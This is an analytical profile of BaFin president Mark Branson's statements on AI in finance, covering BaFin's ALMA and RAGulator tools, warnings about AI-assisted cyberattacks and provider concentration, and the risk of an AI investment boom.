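# Mark Branson on artificial intelligence in finance as president of BaFin

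## Mark Branson, BaFin and the reforms after Wirecard

Mark Branson has been president of BaFin, Germany's Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, since August 2021. BaFin supervises banks, insurers and securities markets. Branson's first programme for the authority had only one sentence on artificial intelligence (AI), but he now discusses it regularly in speeches and interviews. BaFin uses AI on its own data, and Branson's concerns about AI include cyberattacks and an investment boom. Since July 2026 BaFin has also overseen the use of AI at German banks and insurers, a new power covered in Reuters' *Germany's financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* (2026).

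Branson, a British and Swiss citizen, studied mathematics and management at Cambridge and operational research at Lancaster. He worked for the consultancy Coopers & Lybrand and for Credit Suisse, and from 1997 to 2009 he was at the Swiss bank UBS. There he headed group communications, then the securities business in Japan, and finally finance and risk control in the wealth management and Swiss banking division. In 2010 he joined FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, as head of banking supervision, and he later led it for more than seven years.

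This biography accompanies St. Gallen Business Review's *Mark Branson, President of Bafin, on Financial Stability in Turbulent Times*, a long interview in which he discusses Wirecard, the density of European rules and AI. The interview is undated, but its questions refer to a press conference of 28 January 2026 and place the summer of 2021 "just under five years" earlier, so it dates from between February and the summer of 2026.

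BaFin dates from May 2002. In its *Medium-term objectives*, it gives itself the tasks of keeping Germany's financial market stable, honest and in working order, and protecting consumers as a group. It is usually called an "integrated" authority because it covers sectors that some countries divide among several authorities. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, which leaves BaFin with many small ones, more than a thousand by Branson's count. BaFin also licenses new firms, watches trading for insider dealing and manipulation, and checks the accounts of listed companies, the task that brought Branson to Germany.

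### Wirecard and the law that followed

Wirecard, a German payments company once worth $28 billion and widely admired at home, collapsed in June 2020 in one of Europe's largest accounting frauds. BaFin had failed to spot the wrongdoing, and Euronews described its reputation as "battered". In January 2021 the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, dismissed BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, and Hufeld's deputy, Elisabeth Roegele. Scholz announced Branson as the new president in March, according to Central Banking's *New Bafin president takes up role*.

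Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal in 2021 by passing the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity (FISG). Its main change was to make BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts from 2022. Under the previous two-tier system, a private panel had examined accounts first and BaFin second. Branson (2021), in *BaFin's medium-term objectives*, a speech in Frankfurt on 15 November 2021, said that Wirecard had revealed the weaknesses of that system, and promised a directorate of about 60 people, twice the size of the two earlier teams combined. The new rules also let BaFin announce when it is examining a company's accounts outside the normal rota, and publish a partial finding before the examination ends. According to the interviewer for the St. Gallen Business Review, BaFin also gained powers of search and seizure.

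Other changes came alongside the law. By November 2021 BaFin could directly inspect the companies to which banks and insurers outsource their work. New "Focus Units" were already supervising 17 potentially problematic firms, and a task force for urgent forensic inspections was due to follow. The reform also aimed to improve the digital skills of BaFin's staff, strengthen its whistleblower office and rotate staff regularly to change the authority's culture, according to PwC Legal's summary of an August 2022 finance ministry report. Sims and Hübner reported for Reuters that Branson called all this "only the beginning" at his first press conference, in October 2021.

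In his statement to BaFin's annual press conference in May 2022, Branson said that the authority had not always lived up to expectations in its first twenty years (Branson, 2022, *The stability of the German financial system*). Three years later, he was more direct about Wirecard in an interview with the Financial Times: "We didn't meet all the expectations placed on a supervisor" (Storbeck and Müller, 2025, *German watchdog says Wirecard mistakes...*).

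When the St. Gallen Business Review asked Branson in 2026 what had changed, he put earlier intervention first. He said BaFin now restricts the growth of companies with inadequate control systems and places outside monitors in firms with widespread problems. It also publishes its measures every week so that other firms can see what it will not tolerate. On company accounts, he cited more staff, investigations and findings, but stressed speed. He said that checking accounts means looking backwards, and that a finding has a preventive effect only if it concerns recent figures.

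He offered no numbers for any of this, and conceded that a supervisor can hardly measure its own effectiveness because it does not know what it has prevented. In 2021 he had compared the job to that of a football referee, whom people tend to notice after a wrong call. His case rests on individual interventions, which he calls "proof points". These are good evidence that BaFin acts more often and more visibly, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next Wirecard. Branson does not promise that it would. He said an accounting supervisor cannot stop criminal energy at its source. He also admitted one shortcoming, that BaFin still needs to grant licences and approvals faster.

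### Strict rules and simple rules

Although Branson took over BaFin after the Wirecard scandal, he has spent much of his presidency asking for fewer rules, or at least shorter ones. This helps explain his later remarks on AI regulation.

Branson set out his position on regulatory complexity at length in *We have to reduce complexity in our regulation*, the statement for the annual press conference on 14 May 2024 (Branson, 2024). His argument depends on a distinction between calibration and complexity. Calibration is how strict a requirement is, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Complexity is how many requirements there are and how detailed they are. Branson wants to cut complexity but leave calibration alone, because he thinks weaker capital rules lead straight to the next financial crisis.

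Branson illustrates this with road traffic. A speed limit on a dangerous stretch is strict, everyone understands it, and it works, especially if the police enforce it. Too many road signs only confuse drivers, so the city of Wiesbaden regularly reviews its signs and removes those it no longer needs. He used the comparison again in 2026, adding that past a certain point extra signs may distract people from driving safely.

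His example in 2024 was MiCAR, the EU's regulation of markets in cryptoassets. Branson was sure that Europe needed the regulation but doubted that it needed the 52 further legislative acts meant to specify the details. BaFin had 25 people working on those acts in drafting teams and committees, and another 30 part-time. In the 2026 interview he counted the crypto rules among Europe's "very positive" initiatives, which is consistent with his earlier complaint about the volume of detail.

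Two demands follow from the distinction. The first is proportionality, which means lighter requirements for small and simple firms. Branson argued that complexity discriminates against young or small companies, which struggle with rules that large, established ones can handle. He pointed to Switzerland, his former jurisdiction, as proof that a simpler regime for small banks can work. The second is principles-based regulation, under which the law sets aims and leaves firms and supervisors some choice of means. This greater discretion lets supervisors react more quickly to new developments.

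With discretion, 27 national authorities may act in 27 different ways. Branson raised this problem in 2024, saying that principles work only if everyone in Europe applies them with the same understanding. He asked the European supervisory authorities to criticise national supervisors more often and to step in more forcefully where market integrity is at risk.

A year later he seemed less patient with European guidance. In *Europe's financial sector can emerge stronger from these turbulent times*, a statement of 7 May 2025, Branson (2025) repeated the case for principles ("I already argued in favour of this last year") and announced that BaFin would apply some European Banking Authority guidelines only in part. Small banks would not have to follow all of the guidelines on environmental, social and governance risks, because BaFin's own risk management requirements already covered these risks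 through principles. By then, BaFin had also introduced simpler requirements and clarifications in Germany that stood to benefit around 950 credit institutions, three quarters of the national total. Reserving the right to depart from European guidelines is in tension with his wish for uniform practice across Europe. He would presumably answer by appealing to proportionality, since he thought the same guidelines appropriate for larger banks.

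Branson's campaign for simpler rules dates back to at least May 2024, as the statement from that month shows. The interviewer in 2026 dated it to May 2025.

Branson does not favour leniency towards new technology. In *Not the time for softening the rules* (Branson, 2022), an article published for a conference on digital finance, he wrote that BaFin must neither shield established companies from newcomers nor give newcomers a head start through softer standards. He cited the principle "same business, same risks, same rules". He argued that supervisors should be open to a technology but neutral about which companies succeed with it, and that consumers should not serve as guinea pigs for risky innovations.

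### When AI enters his statements

Hufeld, the BaFin president who lost his post over the Wirecard scandal, had often spoken about AI. BaFin published a report of around 200 pages on big data and AI in 2018, and its list of *Speeches* includes a keynote Hufeld gave on machine learning in June 2019 and another speech on AI that October. In the October speech, *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Hufeld, 2019), he discussed questions that supervisors still face.

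Hufeld said board members could not blame the algorithm when something went wrong. Management must answer for the outcome, and BaFin would therefore not accept "black boxes", models whose workings the firm cannot explain. Self-learning models posed a harder problem, because a model that a supervisor has approved for calculating a bank's capital requirement may look different minutes later. Hufeld wondered how much a model would have to change before the bank needed a new approval, and whether supervisors should instead check that the outputs stay within an agreed range. He also asked whether BaFin would one day have to supervise companies that supply data and analysis to the financial markets but offer no financial services themselves. He described ALMA, a system then in development that BaFin would use to find suspicious trades.

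Branson's early statements contain nothing comparable. In his November 2021 speech on BaFin's ten goals for the following four years, he mentioned AI in one sentence, under the eighth goal, digital innovation. He said BaFin would "carefully examine processes that are based on artificial intelligence", and added that consumers should benefit from new technology without undue exposure to its risks.

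After that, AI was absent from his main public statements for some time. In May 2022 he named digitalisation as one of two longer-term risks, referring to outsourcing and the dependence of many firms on a few service providers. That November, in the ECB Supervision Newsletter's *Interview with Mark Branson* (2022), he discussed cyberattacks, cryptoassets and a prototype for machine-readable reporting rules, but not AI. *Learning the right lessons* (Branson, 2023), a speech he gave two months after bank failures in the United States and the rescue of Credit Suisse, is about interest rates and depositors who can now empty a bank in hours, so the absence of AI is unsurprising.

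Branson's January 2024 statement, *Where does BaFin see the greatest risks?* (Branson, 2024), is more telling because technology was its main subject. He reported that some 1,900 financial companies had registered around 20,000 outsourcing arrangements with BaFin, and that the companies thought about half of these would be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. He also discussed cloud providers, hackers who had exploited a flaw in a widely used file transfer program, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which would give supervisors more influence over IT suppliers, but he did not mention AI by name.

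*Digitalisation* (2024), a chapter in BaFin's risk report for the same year, opens with AI and notes that banks already used it in lending and insurers in generating settlement offers for claims. It warns of opaque models and covert discrimination, and says that firms should use AI models only where they can avoid such opacity. It also warns that generative AI can make false statements that readers can hardly recognise as false. Banks did not yet use generative AI widely in standard operations, and BaFin mostly planned to learn more by talking to the industry.

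The structure of the report may explain the difference. It listed seven main risks, including cyberattacks and concentrated IT outsourcing, and put digitalisation in a separate group of longer-running trends. Branson's speech kept largely to the main risks, although he included geopolitics, another of the trends. So at the start of 2024, BaFin's staff were paying attention to AI, but its president did not think it belonged in a short address to the press. The May 2024 statement, on simplifying rules, does not mention AI either.

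These texts were prepared for particular occasions and are only part of what he said in public. Comparing them with Hufeld's speeches also somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the two men, since Hufeld was speaking at technology conferences and Branson mostly at press conferences on the year's risks. In September 2023 Branson and Claudia Buch of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, signed a welcome text in which they asked what effects progress in AI would have (BaFin and Deutsche Bundesbank, 2023). The following day he gave a keynote on dealing with innovation, *Der Umgang mit Innovationen* (Branson, 2023), which is missing from BaFin's list of speeches. He also sat on a banking association panel about AI, the date of which is uncertain. According to Schlüter's *Artificial intelligence*, the panel members agreed that the human factor still mattered.

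BaFin's (2025) press release on Branson's annual press conference in May 2025 covers resilience, proportionality and European guidelines but does not mention AI. In his 2026 interview with the St. Gallen Business Review, however, the interviewer raised AI unprompted twice, asking about machine learning in ALMA and about what would happen if AI disappointed investors.

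## BaFin's own use of AI in supervision

Branson's clearest claims for AI concern a system that BaFin runs. ALMA, its alert and market analysis system, searches trading data for signs of market abuse. Hufeld described it in 2019, when it was still in development. The two main market abuse offences are insider dealing, which is trading on information that the public does not have and that would move the price, and market manipulation, which is distorting the price, for instance by talking up a little-known share one already owns and then selling it.

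### From a trade to a prosecutor

The search starts with BaFin's routine analysis of the securities transactions that banks and other financial firms must report. BaFin also monitors listed companies' announcements of price-sensitive news and follows up information from investors, other authorities and the press. It then compares movements in price and turnover with the information available on the security.

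ALMA's algorithms scan trading on exchanges and other markets for behaviour that may be suspicious. Staff analyse the cases it flags, and if they find enough signs of an offence, they open a formal investigation to establish who was behind the trades. BaFin drops many of these investigations and refers the rest to public prosecutors or its own fines unit. Prosecutors drop most of the cases they receive.

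BaFin added machine learning to ALMA in May 2024. A machine-learning algorithm works out its own test from examples, whereas a conventional algorithm applies a test that somebody has written, such as whether turnover has risen above a certain multiple of its usual level. According to BaFin's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*, the examples were more than 1,500 records of real, conspicuous trading patterns that BaFin had investigated over the previous five years. The new algorithm supplements the older ones, and BaFin says it continuously evaluates and develops them all. BaFin does not say what type of model it chose or which features of a trade count most, and it may have good reason, since a manipulator could use such details to avoid detection.

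An invented example shows where the new algorithm might help. Suppose a company's shares cost €20 and about 10,000 of them change hands on a normal day. In the week before a takeover bid, daily turnover rises to 14,000. The bidder then offers €26, and the price rises almost to that level. A rule that raises an alert only when turnover doubles would miss the increase. But four accounts that had never held the share bought 15,000 of the week's 20,000 extra shares, in small lots through different banks, and sold them within hours of the announcement for a profit of nearly €90,000. If new accounts, small lots and quick sales often occurred together in earlier cases of suspicious trading, a model trained on those cases might raise an alert.

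BaFin's staff would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a newspaper rumour or a tip in an investment newsletter. If they found that one of the buyers lived with a lawyer working on the bid, they would have evidence to give a prosecutor.

A real investigation with a similar outline shows how long the later stages can take. In March 2026, investigators searched premises in six German states over suspected insider dealing in the shares of a Würzburg company, a case that goes back to 2022. The suspects are private individuals who may have known about the planned sale of the company and bought shares before the plans became public. By June their number had almost doubled to 42, and prosecutors expected the investigation to go on for some time, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Illegale Aktiengeschäfte?* (2026). The newspaper does not mention BaFin or ALMA, so the case is not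 evidence for or against the algorithm.

### The claims of June 2025

Branson first publicly made the case for the new algorithm on 2 June 2025, about a year after BaFin introduced it. He told a conference that "the results of this analysis system have become more accurate" and that the chances of being caught "have never been so high", and he reminded his audience that German penalties can be considerable. Sims's *German financial watchdog*, a Reuters report, includes these remarks but does not name the conference. It was very probably BaFin's own capital markets conference, the Kapitalmarktkonferenz 2025, held the same day. The heading of Verena Ross's *Impulsvortrag* (2025) shows that Ross, who chairs the European Securities and Markets Authority, also spoke there.

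The remarks that Sims quotes contain no figures, and "more accurate" could mean that ALMA raises fewer false alarms or that it misses fewer offences. For example, if 500 alerts now produced the same 50 cases worth investigating that 1,000 alerts used to produce, ALMA would be twice as precise but would not have caught anyone new. Branson's second claim, about the chance of being caught, holds only if ALMA misses fewer offences or staff use the time they save on cases they would otherwise have left alone.

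BaFin's account of market abuse in its 2024 report does not give the number of alerts or the rate of false alarms, so outsiders cannot check the first claim. BaFin does publish figures for the later stages, separately for insider dealing and manipulation. The combined figures follow.

| Insider dealing and market manipulation combined | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses with sufficient signs of an offence | 40 | 28 | 42 |
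| Investigations that BaFin completed | 45 | 65 | 66 |
| Investigations that BaFin dropped | 25 | 48 | 41 |
| Cases that BaFin referred to prosecutors or its fines unit | 20 | 17 | 25 |
| People in the referred cases | 49 | 34 | 70 |
| Proceedings that ended at prosecutors, courts or the fines unit | 98 | 70 | 84 |
| Proceedings that ended for lack of proof | 60 | 62 | 47 |
| Final convictions | 5 | 0 | 11 |

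Results in 2024, the first year of machine learning, improved much more on 2023 than on 2022, when ALMA also had no machine learning. Analyses with signs of an offence rose by half from 2023, and the number of people in referred cases doubled. But the number of such analyses was almost the same as in 2022, and BaFin referred a smaller share of its completed investigations, 38% against 44%. A few big cases also account for much of the 2024 total of 70 people, since nine insider referrals involved 48 of them.

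These numbers also need caution because the algorithm was in use for only about eight months of 2024, and many of the investigations BaFin completed that year must have started earlier. A full year such as 2025 would be a fairer test. BaFin also chooses its manipulation cases by risk, concentrating on the largest volumes and the most serious possible breaches, so a change in its priorities could affect the totals as much as a change in its software.

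The convictions are even weaker evidence about the algorithm, because they come so long after the trades. In May 2024, the month BaFin added machine learning to ALMA, a court in Mannheim sentenced three people to several years in prison for manipulating penny stocks. They had bought the shares, promoted them without properly disclosing their interest, and sold them once the price had risen. The trial lasted almost 14 months and rested largely on nine criminal complaints that BaFin had filed between 2018 and 2021. BaFin staff appeared as witnesses and experts.

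The Mannheim case supports Branson's remark about penalties. The court also ordered the confiscation of around €70 million, although its judgment was not yet final when BaFin's report went to press. BaFin counts five insider dealing proceedings in recent years in which trial courts imposed unsuspended prison sentences. Many such cases are missing from the statistics because defendants now tend to exhaust every appeal, a tendency BaFin links to a 2017 law that made it easier to confiscate their gains. Even so, most proceedings end without a conviction. In 2024 prosecutors dropped more than half for lack of proof and over a quarter at their discretion, often in return for a payment.

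Statistics of this kind cannot show whether the chance of being caught has "never been so high". That chance is the share of offenders who are caught, and nobody knows how many offenders there are. Branson may well be right, since BaFin has better tools than it used to, but the published figures would also fit if 2023 had simply been a weak year. His remark was partly a warning to potential offenders, which can deter them whether or not the odds have changed.

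### What Branson expects of machines and of staff

Branson was more restrained in his 2026 interview with the St. Gallen Business Review. Asked whether the new algorithm meant a shift from reacting to cases towards forward-looking supervision based on data, he replied that this was not particularly new. He said machine learning had been part of data analysis long before generative AI, and that BaFin had built it into its daily work in various ways.

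Branson described the task as finding a needle in a haystack, and he applied this to both transactions and small banks. BaFin searches thousands or millions of transactions for suspicious patterns. It also supervises many small banks, of which it counted 1,126 in its 2024 report. Most of them are low-risk, and BaFin has to pick out the few that are "not as benign as we thought". Branson gave no example of an AI tool that does this for banks. The Bundesbank, which examines certain risks at these smaller institutions, was also relying increasingly on AI by 2024, according to heise online's *re:publica 24* (2024).

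Branson argued that because supervisors have limited resources ("We will never have the ability to inspect everything"), they have to choose where to look, and that better data analysis improves the choice. It also lets staff spend less time preparing decisions and more time making them, which Branson called the dividend from digitalisation. In his view, the technology does not replace the supervisor's judgement. He accepted that it could make BaFin "a bit more efficient" but did not think it would make the staff redundant.

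BaFin's checks on company accounts, which are separate from ALMA, show how much the choice of target matters. In 2023 and 2024, 11 of the 15 completed examinations for which BaFin had a specific reason uncovered errors, compared with 14 of the 73 completed sample examinations. BaFin was thus almost four times as likely to find errors when it had a specific reason to look. Branson said that BaFin now often bases its accounting investigations on specific or "data-driven" indications.

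The same figures point to a gap in his argument. In those 14 cases BaFin found errors at companies it had not selected on suspicion. If it had examined only suspicious companies, it would have missed these errors without knowing it. Human judgement is limited in the same way when a system such as ALMA selects what supervisors see, because they can dismiss a false alarm but cannot reconsider a trade that was never flagged.

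This is a practical worry because BaFin trained the algorithm on patterns it had already noticed and investigated. The algorithm should be good at recognising similar patterns, but it has less information about new techniques, or old ones that BaFin has always overlooked. Some of the examples may also not have been offences. BaFin dropped about two thirds of the market abuse investigations it completed between 2022 and 2024, and it does not explain in its report whether the algorithm learned to distinguish these from the cases that went to prosecutors. If BaFin retrains the algorithm mainly on cases the algorithm itself flagged, it could keep missing the same kinds of abuse.

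Branson said that data analysis complements BaFin's older sources of leads, which are auditors, market participants, whistleblowers and its own inspections. These sources can catch some of what ALMA misses. A whistleblower, for example, can report a scheme that leaves no unusual pattern in the trading data. BaFin could also roughly estimate how much ALMA misses by having staff examine a random sample of trades that raised no alert, but Branson did not mention any check of this kind.

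His prediction about jobs is less certain than his point about judgement, because BaFin's budget and management, as well as the technology, will determine whether the hours saved go into better decisions or a smaller staff. When BaFin presented its 2025 annual report in May 2026, it announced plans for more data-driven supervision, with faster and more digital audits, according to PayTechLaw's *The BaFin Annual Report 2025* (2026).

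### RAGulator

BaFin uses ALMA for trading data and a separate AI assistant, RAGulator, for documents. Its employees have had access to RAGulator since April 2025. The public account of the tool comes from an interview with Silke Deppmeyer, the executive director in charge of BaFin's internal administration, which BaFin (2025) published on 7 August.

BaFin receives many thousands of documents every day, including prospectuses and audit reports. RAGulator can search, compare and summarise them, and can also draft, rephrase, translate and correct texts. The name is presumably a pun on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which a program retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Deppmeyer does not explain the name or say which language model BaFin uses.

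Deppmeyer gave confidentiality as the reason for not buying a commercial service. BaFin works with highly sensitive data about the firms it supervises, and an outside provider might use it to train its own models. BaFin's IT divisions therefore built the platform themselves, with help from external experts, and run it entirely in the authority's own data centres so that, in her words, "BaFin's data stays with BaFin." Building it in-house also gave the authority expertise that she said few public bodies have, and its staff have presented RAGulator at conferences in Munich, Vienna, Las Vegas and Boston.

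Deppmeyer described the relationship between AI and staff much as Branson did the following year. She said that AI takes over time-consuming routine work and frees people for more demanding tasks, but that "there is no way it can replace human expertise". She also said that BaFin was only starting to explore what AI could do. She expected the work on searching and comparing large volumes of documents to help BaFin detect anomalies, price manipulation and signs of money laundering in the future.

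Keeping the data in-house protects secrets but does not prevent errors. A summary of an audit report could contain the kind of plausible falsehood BaFin warned about in its 2024 risk report, or omit a paragraph that should have worried the supervisor. Deppmeyer did not say how often RAGulator makes such mistakes or whether staff must check its summaries against the original documents.

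## Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the AI investment boom

Branson left AI out of his January 2024 address on financial risks but included it a year later. In the *Opening Statement by Mark Branson* (2025), which he gave to the press on 28 January, he said that more and more financial firms were using or testing generative AI, and that criminals were using it too. It could help them write malicious code and develop new attack methods. It also let them quickly produce high-quality phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender to trick people into giving away passwords or money. He said this made fraudulent messages much harder to recognise.

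Besides AI, Branson cited international tension, which he said made banks and their service providers attractive targets for hostile states. At an earlier press conference he had called the risk of cyberattacks and IT failures "very big and very present", and BaFin thought attacks had become more likely since Russia's war on Ukraine began, according to The News' *German finance watchdog sees 'very big' risk of cyberattacks*. In January 2025 he spent far longer on quantum computers than on AI. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption banks rely on, and he told firms to prepare at once because thieves can steal data now and decrypt it later.

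Branson expected German financial institutions, which had reported strong earnings for 2024, to invest some of the money in IT security to protect against cyberattacks. He cited International Monetary Fund figures, according to which almost a fifth of the world's cyber incidents over 20 years had hit financial firms, at a cost of almost $12 billion.

He also said that BaFin had received 258 reports of IT incidents in payment services in the first three quarters of 2024, significantly more than in previous years. Two out of three incidents originated at a service provider rather than the supervised institution. BaFin planned more than 30 IT inspections for 2025, including follow-up visits.

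The 258 reports show that either payment systems fail more often or firms report more failures, but Branson did not connect any of the incidents with AI. If about 170 of them began at service providers, banks could not have prevented those just by following his advice to strengthen their own systems. Branson's answer was to supervise the providers more closely. BaFin would monitor companies that serve many financial firms and join European teams that examine the most critical IT suppliers, including the largest cloud companies.

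### Claude Mythos and the press conference of May 2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A BaFin spokesperson told the newspaper Handelsblatt that other companies would probably release similar models. osna.fm's *German Regulators Warn Banks About Cyber Risks Posed by Advanced AI Models* reports that banks should therefore expect more weaknesses to be discovered and be ready to fix them quickly.

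The banks sounded calmer. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank and heads the Association of German Banks, said on 20 April that the model was no cause for panic, though banks had to consider it in their daily risk management. Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren't Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) reported that the association had set up a working group to advise its members, especially the smaller ones.

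At BaFin's annual press conference on 12 May, Branson said that the new models could find many weaknesses in new and existing IT systems "with remarkable speed" and exploit them "ever more rapidly", as Sims reported in *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks*. Firms had to prepare for more potential points of attack and "must patch these vulnerabilities far more quickly", according to FStech's *BaFin warns of increasing cyber risks as it increases tech inspections*.

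This went well beyond his warning of January 2025, when he described AI as helping criminals write code or emails. He was now describing models that could search for weaknesses themselves and carry out part of an attack.

Banks need to install a correction, or patch, for a known flaw before attackers work out how to use it. In a hypothetical case, a bank needs 30 days to test and install a patch after a flaw becomes known, and attackers need 40 days to work out how to use the flaw, so the bank finishes ten days ahead. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the bank is open to attack for 25 days. AI may also uncover so many flaws at once that the bank's staff fall behind.

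Branson said the industry could afford better protection, which he called "an urgent and essential investment". He had made the same argument about 2024 earnings. It is stronger for the industry as a whole than for each firm, because a profitable sector can still contain small banks with old systems and few IT specialists.

### Shorter inspections and faster patching

BaFin responded with a new division for what Branson called "IT spotlight" inspections. These targeted checks take far less time than a full review, so BaFin can carry out more of them and react sooner to a new threat or a recent incident.

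The old pace of 30 inspections a year shows why Branson wanted shorter ones. At that rate, BaFin would need nearly four decades to visit each of Germany's 1,126 small banks once, even if it inspected no insurers. BaFin chooses its targets by risk and does not try to visit every bank, but few banks can have thought an IT inspection likely. Shorter visits could change that. They also suit Mythos-type threats, because an inspector can check fairly quickly whether a bank knows which systems it runs and how long it takes to patch them. A short visit is less likely to uncover deeper problems, such as a board that does not understand its own IT, so BaFin will still need full reviews. Sims and FStech mention no target for the number of spotlight inspections, so the gain is hard to estimate.

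Nikolas Speer, BaFin's executive director for banking supervision, gave the keynote at a webinar on Mythos on 24 June. *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026), the Association of German Banks' summary of the event, gives BaFin's position that full compliance with DORA and good basic security are a solid foundation for dealing with the new models, but that firms must also be able to assess and fix a growing number of flaws quickly, starting with their most critical systems. They also need a plan for old systems that can no longer be patched, and must consider weaknesses at their IT suppliers as well as their own.

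Patching faster is difficult for banks because they have to keep services running while they change the underlying software, and old systems make both patching and automation difficult. The webinar participants also recommended automating much of the work, with a person still involved, and using AI to look for flaws before attackers find them.

The ECB made more formal demands of the large banks it supervises. In a letter on 7 July, covered in Euronews' *EZB mahnt Banken zu besserem Schutz vor KI-Cyberangriffen* (2026), it required them to submit a comprehensive action plan by 31 October. The same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a warning about the most advanced AI models. The law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* that many people expected similar requirements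 for smaller banks, including those under BaFin.

Some of these requirements would fit Branson's campaign for simpler rules better than others. Requiring faster patching would make the rules stricter without making them much more complex, a distinction he draws himself. Spotlight inspections would help enforce the rules, much as police checks help enforce a speed limit. But if BaFin asked more than a thousand small banks for action plans like those the ECB wanted, it would add the kind of paperwork he has spent years trying to reduce.

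### The attacks of autumn 2026

In August, Germany's domestic intelligence service and Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) predicted that more capable AI models would increase the threat of cyberattacks, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026). IT Finanzmagazin's *Cyberangriffe* (2026) reports that foreign intelligence services were also paying more attention to German banks and insurers, and that AI was changing the pattern of attacks.

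On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

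Branson was therefore right about speed, at least in Britain. His advice also looks sound, because patching promptly is a large part of good security practice. However, the British findings are less alarming than some of the reaction to Mythos. The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly hit firms that had neglected known precautions, whereas many people had feared a flood of attacks through unknown flaws, against which even a well-run bank would have little defence.

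The British centre looked at all kinds of organisations, so its findings may not hold for German banks, which have had to meet DORA's requirements since January 2025. Attackers who relied on cheap open models were probably not using anything as capable as Mythos, so what happened in the autumn may be a poor guide to what will happen if attackers get hold of models of that strength.

Branson does not appear to have commented publicly on these attacks by early December. The ECB's vice-president warned on 16 November that attacks could become faster and more sophisticated as AI systems grew more autonomous, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

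### Dependence on a few AI and cloud providers

A bank's security also depends on companies it does not control. Branson made this point about outsourcing in January 2024, and BaFin listed reliance on very few IT providers among its six main financial market risks for 2026. Most of these providers are outside Germany. BaFin planned to analyse these dependencies across the whole sector using the registers of IT suppliers that firms must keep under DORA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of the risk report.

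Speer extended the argument to AI on 4 December 2025, at an online BaFin event on the first year of DORA. His speech was published as Speer (2025), *Keynote zur „IT-Aufsicht im Finanzsektor*. He saw "an increasing clustering" of AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and data centres, according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*. These companies buy shares in one another, sell one another computing power and sign other contracts that outsiders find hard to understand. Speer expected this to create a concentration risk in the medium term. He told banks they would face "at least the same challenges" with AI as they already did with cloud services.

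A bank may wrongly think it has spread its risk. It might buy an AI service for checking loans from one company and another for answering customers from a second, and later discover that both run in the same provider's data centres. An outage there would stop both services.

By June 2026 BaFin also saw a dependence on the few companies, all outside the EU, that supply the best AI models for finding security flaws. These models can help defenders as well as attackers, so a German bank might need a foreign supplier's permission to test its own defences with the best available tool. Several American banks already had access to Mythos by May, while other banks around the world were trying to get it. At the time of the webinar, the conditions for access and the legal requirements were changing almost daily.

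In October the head of the BSI, Claudia Plattner, criticised the leading AI companies for being lax about their own cybersecurity, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026).

### The AI investment boom

The ties that Speer described are financial as well as technical, and Branson has warned that investors may be expecting too much of the companies involved. In January 2025, speaking about markets generally, he said that a "party mood" had developed in parts of the financial markets and that a bigger party leads to a bigger hangover. Technology shares had fallen steeply the day before, after a cheap Chinese AI model made investors doubt the value of the leading AI companies. Sims and O'Donnell reported the remark and the fall in shares together for Reuters, but Branson did not mention AI in that passage.

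Branson presented BaFin's 2026 risk report in Frankfurt on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Germany's BaFin Issues Starkest Warning Yet on Private Credit*, 2026; *Märkte in Hochstimmung*). He said the risk was growing that financial stability would have to pass a "Härtetest", or endurance test. One possible cause he named was disappointment about progress in AI, on which many valuations and growth forecasts depend, according to his interviewer at the St. Gallen Business Review.

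BaFin similarly said in the report that it was unclear whether the facts would justify the "growth and price euphoria" about AI. SAFE's *BaFin risk report* (2026) notes that BaFin also saw "no reason for alarmism", because most banks and insurers were profitable and had enough capital.

In the interview, Branson compared the present with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors put too much money into internet companies before share prices crashed. The internet still changed how people do business, and he expects "something similar" from AI. He thinks some of today's ideas and companies will fail even though the technology is important. He did not predict the timing or size of a correction.

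Branson also explained how losses could reach the financial firms he supervises. He described the first two steps below when asked about AI, and the links to banks and insurers mostly when discussing private credit in general.

1. Investors are making what he called "a very concentrated bet" on certain approaches to AI. The bet runs from AI firms through software firms and chip suppliers to data centres and energy providers, all of which are planning for the same growth in demand.
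2. Much of the money is borrowed, and much of the borrowing comes through private credit, which means loans from investment funds and other lenders that are not banks.
3. If AI earns less than investors hope, some of the borrowers cannot repay, and the funds lose money.
4. Banks have lent to these funds and insurers have invested in them, so part of the loss falls on the regulated financial system.

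In a hypothetical example, a fund lends €700 million to the owner of a data centre, using €500 million from insurers and other investors and €200 million borrowed from a bank. The main tenant, an AI company, fails, and the fund recovers only €400 million. The bank has first claim and gets its €200 million back. The investors receive the remaining €200 million and lose €300 million. The bank would lose money only if the fund recovered less than €200 million.

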